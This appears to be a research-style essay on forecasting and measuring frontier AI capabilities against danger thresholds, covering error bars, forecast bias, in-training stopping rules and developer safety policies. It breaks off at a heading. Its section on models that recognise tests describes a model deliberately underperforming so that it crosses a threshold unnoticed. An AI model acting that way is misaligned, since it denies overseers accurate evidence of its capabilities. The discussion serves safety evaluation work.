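We can use these intervals in the margin formula if we treat them as 95 percent intervals with normally distributed errors, measured in months. Such an interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 2.8 months for Mythos Preview and 3.1 months for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that tolerates a 1 percent chance of being over the threshold would need a margin of 6 or 7 months even for the model it already has.

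Each new record model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has typically been about 4 months of progress ahead of the previous one. If a developer measures its model one such step below the threshold, there is an 8 to 10 percent chance that the model is already above it. Uncertainty about a model's current capability can therefore exceed its distance from the threshold, even without any forecasting error.

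Suppose the developer wants to train a model one step better and can forecast the size of that step with a standard deviation of 2 months, which would be impressive. If the forecast error is independent of the error in measuring the current model, the total standard deviation is √(2.8² + 2²), or 3.4 months. A 1 percent tolerance then requires the forecast to be about 8 months below the threshold, so the current model has to be measured at about 12 months below it. Forecasting the step perfectly would only reduce the 12 months to between 10 and 11.

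Assuming a normal distribution is probably too optimistic, because the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extends further up than down. The upper end, 40 hours, is about 7 months of progress above the estimate of 11.3 hours, while the lower end, 5 hours, is less than 5 months below it. This asymmetry is expected when a test has many easy tasks and few hard ones. An evaluator can be fairly sure that the model is at least moderately capable, but much less sure that it isn't far more capable than the estimate suggests.

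Error bars of this kind arguably exaggerate the problem. Mowshowitz says that, in his experience, the measurements in Anthropic's capability index mostly have a lot less error than the official error bars imply. Part of the error also comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model on the same test. If the tasks happen to suit AI models, old and new models will both score too high, but the difference between them may still be accurate.

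That helps a developer forecast the next step, but it doesn't show how far the current model is from a threshold defined by events outside the test, such as a successful attack on a defended network. The shared error would cancel only if the threshold were a score on the same test. The developer would then have to know which score is dangerous, as it would with a limit on the loss.

Published measurements are also out of date by the time anyone reads them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training an unreleased model, Model 3, in August or September and another, Model 4, in September or October. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, so Anthropic already had a newer model when it published the system card. Mowshowitz thinks the two are fairly close in ability. Even so, the relevant margin for a developer's next run is that of its best internal model, which outsiders usually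 can't see.

### What does "cannot rule out" mean?

Developers often report that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and the next month it found that Astra had reached that level. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it hadn't established that the model did.

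Findings like these usually mean that the error bars extend past the threshold, even if the model measures below it. The wording doesn't show how likely a crossing is, since a developer with a 1 percent tolerance could use the same words for a probability of 2 percent or 60 percent. Publishing the probability, or at least the interval, would be far more useful. The Mythos 5.2 figures show that about a third of the refits reached the threshold, whereas for CB-2 readers have only the phrase "some uncertainty".

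How a developer acts while it is uncertain matters a great deal. Suppose its models keep improving and its measurements have an interval 11 months wide, like the one for Mythos Preview. It can no longer rule out a crossing once the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold, but it can't be confident of one until the lower end does, 11 months of progress later. At 4 months per record model, a developer that waits for proof could train nearly three more generations in the meantime.

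Acting as soon as a developer can't rule out a crossing is the safer policy, and both companies have sometimes followed it. But a developer with poor tests would have to restrict safe models, and every model would eventually trigger the rule as the tests saturated. That gives developers a good reason to pay for harder tests, though it may also tempt them to drop the rule.

Anthropic moved away from strict thresholds in February 2026. hugobowne's *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that the company's revised policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is understandable when the tests can't show which side of a threshold a model is on. But an overall assessment doesn't give forecasters a level that capabilities must stay below, which the optimist argument needs. Mowshowitz complains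 that Anthropic's judgments about the thresholds come down to "vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions have been good.

### Do cautious thresholds leave enough room?

An optimist can reply that developers deliberately set their thresholds early, so that crossing one triggers better safeguards while there is still time to build them. Crossing one by accident therefore shouldn't be a catastrophe. Recent experience partly supports this, since models have crossed OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-1 without causing a catastrophe.

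If severe harm becomes possible only B months of progress past the threshold, the margin that matters is M + B. A developer exactly at the threshold, with the same measurement error as for GPT-5.6 Sol, would need B to be at least 7 months for a 1 percent tolerance and about 9.5 months for 0.1 percent. A buffer of a year or two would be more than enough. But none of the definitions above includes an estimate of B, which is at least as hard to measure as the threshold.

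A developer can also use up the buffer by continuing to train. Each record model uses about 4 months, so three models use up a 12-month buffer, whether the developer crossed the threshold by accident or on purpose. The optimist therefore can't count the same 12 months both as protection against bad measurements and as room for further training.

Early thresholds also do little good unless the safeguards they trigger work. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it hadn't noticed earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* connects the gap to a worse retrospective rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, which CB-1 covers. A developer that discovers such a gap after crossing the threshold has been relying on the buffer without knowing it.

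Crossing the threshold for automated AI research shortens the time available. A buffer that would have lasted 12 months at the old pace lasts six once the pace doubles, and less if the faster research speeds up progress again. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next year, but wasn't confident in that assessment.

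## Do models turn out more capable than forecast, and can forecasts be corrected for it?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. That assumption may be wrong, because since 2021 models have passed one test after another years earlier than forecast. If a developer's forecasts are usually too low, it has less margin than it thinks.

The claim that forecast errors skew upward can mean several things, with different remedies. It may mean that the median forecast is too low, so more than half of models turn out more capable than expected. If forecasts are usually too low by about three months of progress, the developer can add that much to its next forecast.

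It may instead mean that upward errors have a longer tail, so the typical forecast is about right but nearly all the very large errors are upward. Adding a constant to every forecast does little to correct this, because the constant that suits a typical run is close to zero.

A bias can also grow with how far ahead a developer forecasts. If the developer extends a trend and progress turns out to be faster, its forecast for next month will be slightly too low and its forecast for next year much too low. The right correction then depends on how far ahead the forecast is.

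### Forecasts that were too low

The best-known misses come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 percent, and it reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the best score was about 68 percent. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Models also improved somewhat faster than forecast at video recognition, but more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to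 fool them.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the best MATH score for 2026, and they faced no such limit. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

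The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. Because the best score can't fall below its starting value of 6.9 percent, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high, but as much as 87 points too low. For this reason alone, errors will have a long upper tail whenever forecasters expect little progress on a record score.

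In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions) took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their results on the 38 questions settled so far. Four were about AI: scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four, AI experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave it 9.7 percent. For the gold-medal performance, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, AI experts gave a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

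If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 0.2 percent chance of all four happening. But two of the questions were about mathematics, and a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores together, so the results were closer to one large surprise than to four. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

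The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts every month. Its post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent after the survey closed, about four or more years early. But a comment on the post points out that this was five problems out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the best of several such models would do so more often.

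For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the longest time horizon, at 80 percent success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to rise to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts may have been extending a trend that was already out of date. Their median forecast matches a doubling every seven months from April to the end of December, whereas a doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours.

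### Two explanations for the surprises in hacking

In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented that figure to the public. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

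If progress is g times as fast as a forecaster assumes, then after t months the forecast is too low by

t × (1 − 1/g)

months of progress, measured at the true pace. A forecaster who assumed eight months when the truth was 4.7 would be 2.5 months too low after half a year and 5 months too low after a year.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as not knowing whether the two newer models are "an isolated break" or part of a faster trend. How to correct the forecast depends on which it is. If the break is isolated, it belongs to the long upper tail of forecast errors, and the old trend is still a reasonable guide once the forecaster starts from the new level. If the trend is faster, forecasts based on the old one will fall further below actual capability every month.

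### The forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters did better in 2025, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI and expected rapid progress. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for January 2026 by extrapolating from published data.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Outcome at end of 2025 |
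|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The survey medians were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of this accuracy came from hindsight. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast respondents had made for the end of 2025. Respondents who answered after o3's result gave much higher forecasts, which helped raise the final median to 40 percent.

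Both groups made their largest error on the hacking test. Many survey respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny, so part of the survey's error may not have come from misjudging capability.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI's models would move up a level on the company's own scale of dangers, which is the closest these forecasters came to predicting a threshold crossing. The median probabilities were 60 percent for hacking and 65 percent for autonomy (both from low to medium), and 30 percent for biological, chemical and similar weapons (from medium to high). The models moved up in all three categories. By average squared error, the usual scoring rule, these forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Respondents expected AI to give non-experts less help with weapons than it did. Three questions are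 a very small sample, but the forecasters were evidently less accurate about thresholds than about benchmark scores.

### What backtests leave out

A forecaster can test a method by fitting it to older models and predicting the results of newer ones, which are already known. Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods this way with 38 models. The method they went on to use extends a straight line through frontier models' ratings from human comparisons of their answers, then converts the rating to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. Its root-mean-square error was 9.5 points, compared with 8.2 for the best method, which used a general score calculated from other benchmarks, and 19.7 for the worst.

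These figures give the size of the errors without their direction, so nobody can use them to correct a bias. The square of the root-mean-square error is

b² + s²

where b is the average error and s is the standard deviation around it. An error of 9.5 points could come from a method with no bias and a standard deviation of 9.5, which would need a margin of 22 points for a 1 percent tolerance. It could also come from a method that is always about 9 points too low, with a standard deviation of 3. A developer that knew this could add the 9 points to its forecast and manage with a margin of 7.

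Two of the three forecasts for January 2026 were too low, by 16 points on Cybench and 0.40 on RE-Bench, while the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high. The RE-Bench miss was about 24 percent of the scale's estimated maximum of 1.67, slightly more than the 22-point margin would have covered. But the forecast used scores from tests in which little effort was made to get the best performance out of the models, and the later score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the growing amount of computation that models use while answering.

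They also predicted dates, and this time the long tail was on the late side. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models passed it by the end of 2025, a year before the central date but still within the interval. Date forecasts are normally lopsided like this. If a threshold is 12 months away at the expected pace, progress at half that pace delays it by 12 months, while progress at one and a half times that pace brings it forward by only 4. Uncertainty about the pace can therefore be symmetrical in capability but still produce a long tail of late dates, which is no reason for a developer to worry less about an early crossing.

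A second backtest has a clear direction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. They then extended the trend in the best models' capability as it stood at the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year, probably because of the spread of reasoning models. They had deliberately picked the least favourable starting date, just before those models appeared, so this is one unlucky case and says little about how the method usually does.

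### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and progress accelerating sharply. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable quantities progressed at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of forecast progress would take about 18 months. The project explains that part of the shortfall came from overestimating how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

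Older records are also mixed. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned questions on AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had been settled by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

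Predicted dates for human-level AI can't show whether forecasts underestimate progress, because no one yet knows the correct date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, although individual forecasters sometimes move theirs later. A consistent drift may be a sign of bias, since forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. But a single unexpected development, such as reasoning models, could also have moved all the forecasts at once.

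People have underestimated language models' test scores more often than they have overestimated them, and their largest errors were underestimates. But the record as a whole doesn't show that AI generally exceeds forecasts. The pattern is most consistent for hacking, where the survey, the extrapolation and both of AISI's trends were all too low. The evidence that outcomes have a long upper tail is better than the evidence that median forecasts are too low, partly because record scores can't fall.

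Nearly all these forecasts also came from outsiders, who had to guess what companies would train and when they would publish it. A developer knows its own plans, so its errors should be smaller, though its forecasts could still be consistently too high or too low.

### Adding the bias to the forecast

A stable bias is the easiest kind to deal with. Suppose a forecast puts a model six months below the danger threshold, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2.6 months. With no bias, the exceedance probability is 1 percent. If past forecasts were three months too low at the median, it is

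1 − Φ((6 − 3)/2.6) = 12 percent

The developer can correct for this by adding three months to the forecast, but the model then appears only three months below the threshold. To get back to 1 percent, the original forecast would have to put the model nine months below. The correction makes the forecast less biased but no more precise, and the developer has to stop or wait three months of progress earlier.

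Nine months is enough only if the developer knows the bias exactly. If it has to estimate the bias and the standard deviation from n past errors, and these are normally distributed, the required margin is

b + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where b is the average past error, s is the standard deviation and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the same figures and a 1 percent tolerance, twenty past forecasts give 9.8 months and five give 13.7. A developer that has made only five comparable forecasts therefore needs almost five months more than one that knows its bias.

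A correction also has to use the right forecasters' record. After the first year's misses, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The Metaculus forecasts were similar and, in his view, slightly better. But the MMLU result fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' distribution for the second year running, although they had a month longer than he did. He had publicly warned that their median of 72.5 percent looked too low, since combining two existing techniques should already give about 74 percent.

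The errors therefore depended on who was forecasting and how. No fixed number of points or months will correct every AI forecast, so a developer should base its corrections on the errors of its own method. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register capability predictions before large training runs. If it published those predictions alongside the results, outsiders could check both the bias in its forecasts and the correction for it.

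Steinhardt also listed ways in which the scores could improve, such as larger models, better prompting and further training on mathematics, and estimated what each would contribute, rather than just adding a constant. He expected only some of the improvements he listed for MATH to happen, but most of them did. He also forgot that larger models would get more training data. Two forecasts can't show that this approach will keep working, but they do show that forecasters can improve after a year of poor forecasts.

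### Why a constant doesn't fix a long tail

Suppose the forecast error averages zero in nine runs out of ten, with a standard deviation of two months, and in the tenth an unexpected improvement in method adds six months to the error. The median error is only 0.3 months, so correcting for it would hardly change the forecasts. Yet a model forecast to be six months below the threshold would cross it about 5 percent of the time, almost always because of the unexpected improvement.

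To bring this down to 1 percent, the developer would need a margin of about 8.6 months, compared with 4.7 months without the occasional jump. The developer could easily fail to notice the difference, because a method with these errors has a 35 percent chance of going ten runs without a jump.

The MATH forecasts of 2021 may have failed in this way. A correction based on the typical error of earlier years would not have accounted for a single result that raised accuracy from about 7 to 50 percent.

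### When the pace changes

A correction that worked for years can also become outdated. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability began to improve faster around April 2024. The rate nearly doubled, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year (g = 1.96). Forecasts based on the old trend would have been 2.9 months too low after six months and 5.9 months too low after a year.

Suppose a developer had already corrected for a three-month bias and kept a nine-month margin. If it extended the old trend for six months past the break, its total bias would be 5.9 months. The correction would cover only three of those months, so the exceedance probability would be 12 percent again.

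The developer could also overcorrect. Refitting its trend to data from after the break may remove much of the old bias. If the developer still adds three months after that, its forecasts will be too high.

AI-assisted research could change the pace of progress again. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had recently sped up by a factor of two, though it also considered factors of 1.3 and 3 plausible. Progress that would take six months at the old pace would arrive 1.4 months early at 1.3 times that pace, three months early at twice the pace and four months early at three times, so no single correction suits the whole range.

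If AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, the pace of progress will keep rising and the bias will grow faster than the forecast's length. If the pace rises steadily and doubles each year, a forecast that assumes a constant pace would be too low by 1.2 months of progress at the starting pace after six months, and by 5.3 months after twelve, which is more than four times as much.

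Some apparent changes in the pace of progress come from changes in how it is measured. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had scored on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon tests. Models one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If a developer correctly forecast a gain of two doublings on the old version but measured the result on the new one, it would see a gain of about 2.4 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the extra 0.4 doublings would look like 1.6 months of progress beyond the forecast. The developer should rescore its old models on the new version before using the difference to correct its forecasts.

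### Is a doubtful correction better than none?

A developer that leaves its forecasts uncorrected assumes that their bias is zero. After several models in a row have turned out more capable than forecast, that is usually a worse guess than the past average. Even a bias that may have gone can change the decision. Suppose a forecast puts the next model seven months below the threshold, again with a standard deviation of 2.6 months. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.4 percent if the bias has gone and 6 percent if it is still three months. A developer with a 1 percent tolerance should wait unless it is at least 89 percent sure that the bias has gone.

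Most of those waits will turn out to be unnecessary. Even if the bias is still there, 94 out of 100 models in this position would have stayed below the threshold. The break-even rule accounts for the unnecessary waits, but not for their effect on the people who apply it. After several of them, staff will find it easier to argue, sometimes correctly, that the correction is too large.

A developer could instead enlarge its correction only when it detects an acceleration. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of pace within two or three months. Their method also raised an alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54 percent under some conditions. At the 38 percent rate, if there is a one-in-five chance that the pace has doubled, about three alarms in five will be false, even if the method detects every real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend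 using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The delay in detection is easier to manage. If the pace doubles and the developer notices three months later, its forecast is behind by 1.5 months of progress at the new pace. The developer can keep that much extra margin at all times and treat an alarm as a reason to run more tests and temporarily widen the margin. A false alarm then requires only some testing and perhaps a short delay, which is much less disruptive than abandoning a run.

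The developer also needs to decide in advance what would make it discard the correction. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying such reassessments to observable events, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. For a training run, the developer could also reassess after a change of test, a new training method, or two forecasts in a row that miss by more than their stated error. If it waits until a promising run is close to the threshold, it will have a strong incentive to conclude that the old bias no longer applies.

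## Can testing during the run replace a precise forecast?

A developer that tests checkpoints during training needs a much shorter forecast than a developer that predicts the whole run. After each test result, it only has to decide whether to train until the next one, so it only has to forecast the gain up to then. This answers much of the criticism about forecast errors, because errors have less time to grow. A forecaster who assumes half the true pace will miss six months' worth of progress after a year, but only half a month's worth after one month.

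### A rule for stopping

Let T be the danger threshold and C the measured capability of the latest checkpoint. Four things can put the model closer to T than C suggests:

- g, the gain between one test and the next
- w, the gain while staff wait for a test's results
- e, the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do with better prompting, tools or further training
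- u, an allowance for measurement error

When staff tested the checkpoint, its true capability could have been as high as C + e + u. If they let the run continue, their next chance to stop it comes when the next results arrive, and by then the model has gained another g + w. They should therefore stop the run as soon as

T − C ≤ g + w + e + u

The right-hand side is the buffer. If g is 1 month of progress, w is 0.5, e is 2 and u is 3, the buffer is 6.5 months of progress. Testing twice as often would shorten it by only half a month, because 5 of the 6.5 months are e and u, which come from not knowing how capable the existing checkpoint is.

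Three months is also a small allowance for measurement error. METR's intervals for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol imply a standard deviation of about 3 months. Even if the other three terms are exactly right, a model at the edge of the buffer therefore has a 16 percent chance of crossing the threshold before the next results. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires a u of 2.33 × 3 = 7 months, which increases the buffer to 10.5 months.

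Testing still helps. Without it, a developer planning a run that should add 4 months of progress, with a standard deviation of 2, would have to start at a measured distance of at least

4 + 2 + 2.33 × √(3² + 2²) = 14.4 months

where the second term is the elicitation gap. Tests during the run save about 4 of those months.

Repeated tests could save more, depending on where the measurement errors come from. Suppose a developer uses the 6.5-month buffer and tests a model nine times, at one-month steps from 9.5 to 1.5 months below the threshold. The chance that no result falls inside the buffer is 16 percent if the error is the same every time, and about 1 in 400 if the errors are independent. Errors from luck on individual tasks are close to independent between checkpoints, but errors from the choice of tasks are not, because a collection that leaves out one kind of hacking leaves it out at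 every checkpoint. A developer may therefore gain more by varying the tasks than by running the same ones more often.

All these figures are in months of progress, which can pass much faster than calendar months. If a reinforcement learning run makes four months of progress in eight weeks, staff must test every two weeks and get the results within one week to keep to the figures in the example.

### Test intervals in company policies

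Developers first set their test intervals in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase, while OpenAI's draft policy of the same year aimed for every twofold increase, according to comments on the draft by the non-profit SaferAI. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are behind the leaders, uses a fourfold increase or six months, whichever comes first.

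To compare these intervals with the buffer, we need a rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustration in which computation and efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, an r-fold increase takes

12 × ln r / ln 9 months

| Increase in effective compute | Where it comes from | Months at 9× a year | Months at twice that pace (81× a year) |
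|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | one-month interval in the example | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2-fold | OpenAI's 2023 draft | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's 2023 policy, METR's template | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6-fold | Anthropic's 2023 buffer | 9.8 | 4.9 |

At the ninefold pace, a fourfold interval alone is longer than the 6.5-month buffer. To test once per month of progress, a developer would have to test at every 20 percent increase.

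Anthropic's first policy combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning while a model was well below the level of concern. A fourfold gain between tests would leave a factor of 1.5 of that buffer, or 2.2 months, to cover the wait, the elicitation gap and measurement error, but in the example those three add up to 5.5 months.

Anthropic also had trouble establishing the buffer it had promised. A review from October 2024, reproduced on the company's page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026), found that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company's methods couldn't give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.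 This is a problem for the view that testing can replace a precise forecast, because a buffer is itself a short-term forecast.

The review also found that staff had finished the latest tests three days after a three-month deadline because they spent more time drawing out the model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. In effect, it accepted a larger g in return for a smaller e. If the deadline were the only limit on the interval, the extra three months between tests would be worthwhile only if better testing reduced the other terms by at least three months.

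Anthropic's current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. Both deadlines are for publishing an analysis, and the 30 days begin only once Anthropic has recognised the danger. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 of the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

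METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers. Nine cover how often to test, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven cover drawing out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the developers whose policies include all three. Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The second version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards once a model under development reaches Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI can comply only if it tests during the run or forecasts the result well.

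METR's template comes closest to the stopping rule. Before training a leading model further, the developer must write a safety case for how much more training would be safe, and a third party must approve it. The developer must then stop training once it reaches that amount. But the safety case draws on scaling laws as well as test results, so the developer still needs a forecast.

### Can an ability appear between two tests?

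SaferAI worried that a fourfold interval between tests was too long. Its example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Citing earlier research, SaferAI says this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It infers that something else could change the risk within a threefold increase or less.

If such an ability starts to develop just after a test and progresses evenly with the logarithm of compute, it will be 86 percent complete by the next test when tests are run at every fourfold increase in compute. It will be 43 percent complete if tests are run at every doubling, and 11 percent complete if they are run at every 20 percent increase.

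One example doesn't show that dangerous abilities develop this quickly, and in-context learning is harmless in itself. But Bhagia and colleagues saw similarly sudden improvement within single runs on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Anthropic's August risk report also listed as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

A developer should therefore set g to the largest plausible gain between two tests, not the usual gain. If a jump of 6 months is plausible, the 6.5-month buffer becomes 11.5 months. The developer can shrink the buffer by tracking a measure that moves before the ordinary score does, such as the logarithm of the pass rate, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, though it must run enough attempts to see rare successes.

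### How much can better methods add?

The elicitation gap is probably the hardest term to estimate. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which the tester keeps the best of a model's N attempts. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

Repeated attempts can matter a great deal to an attacker who can tell when one has worked. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of N succeeds with probability

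1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed at least once half the time even with p at 6.7 percent. On METR's curve with k = 1, a model has that per-attempt success rate on tasks 14 times as long as its time horizon. This difference is 3.8 doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The actual gain is smaller because real attempts are far from independent, and a model that lacks the right idea on one attempt will often lack it on all ten. But even one doubling would equal four months of progress, twice the allowance in the example.

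Further training can add more still, because a pretraining checkpoint has not yet had the reinforcement learning that will turn it into a finished model. Reinforcement learning probably accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. To test a pretraining checkpoint fairly, a developer would first have to put a copy through at least a short version of this training, which makes e smaller but w larger. In the eight-week run above, each extra four weeks of preparation and testing would add 2 months of progress to the buffer. The developer could reduce w to zero by pausing the run until the results arrive, but it would have to leave expensive chips idle or find other work for them.

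Under METR's template, evaluators should try as hard to elicit dangerous capabilities as a malicious person with full access to the model might. They could train it to attempt harmful tasks, connect it to the most useful tools or have several copies work together. Developers should also measure how scores change with the effort spent on elicitation. If the scores have stopped rising, the model can probably do little more than the tests show, at least with the methods the evaluators know. If the scores are still rising, the developer can extend the curve to estimate how much more the model could do.

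New ways of using a model can widen the gap after the last test. SaferAI expects that within a year of a model's release, people will probably have better ways of using it than the evaluators tried. If those methods were worth a fivefold increase in effective compute, they would add almost 9 months of progress at the pace of ninefold a year. A developer can respond by retesting the model and restricting access, but only while it controls every copy.

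### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and could deliberately do worse. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In its August report, the company lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

Deliberate underperformance would be worse than ordinary measurement error because it could grow as the model approached the threshold. With the 6.5-month buffer and no measurement error, an honest model with a 2-month elicitation gap tests as entering the buffer when it is 4.5 months below the threshold. If the model also hides half of every gain from 8 months below the threshold onwards, it doesn't test as entering the buffer until it is 1 month below. The run can gain 1.5 months before the next results arrive, so if the model is tested just before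 it is 1 month below, the run could pass the threshold before the next results.

More frequent tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this, since the model could deliberately underperform in all of them. Training a copy of the model on the tested task may help, because the training rewards success and penalizes underperformance. Evaluators can also look for signs of deception in the model's written reasoning, although Pachocki expects the main current auditing methods to become less effective as models improve.

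Developers could also select for misleading results by accident. SaferAI describes a developer that reaches a threshold, returns to the last checkpoint, changes something such as the mix of training data, and trains again until the model passes. This favours models that score low on the tests over models that are less dangerous. A model whose expected score is one standard deviation over the limit passes by luck 16 percent of the time. If the developer trains five such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58 percent. A developer that retrains after a bad result should therefore judge the new model on tests it hasn't used before.

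### Harm during the run or the tests

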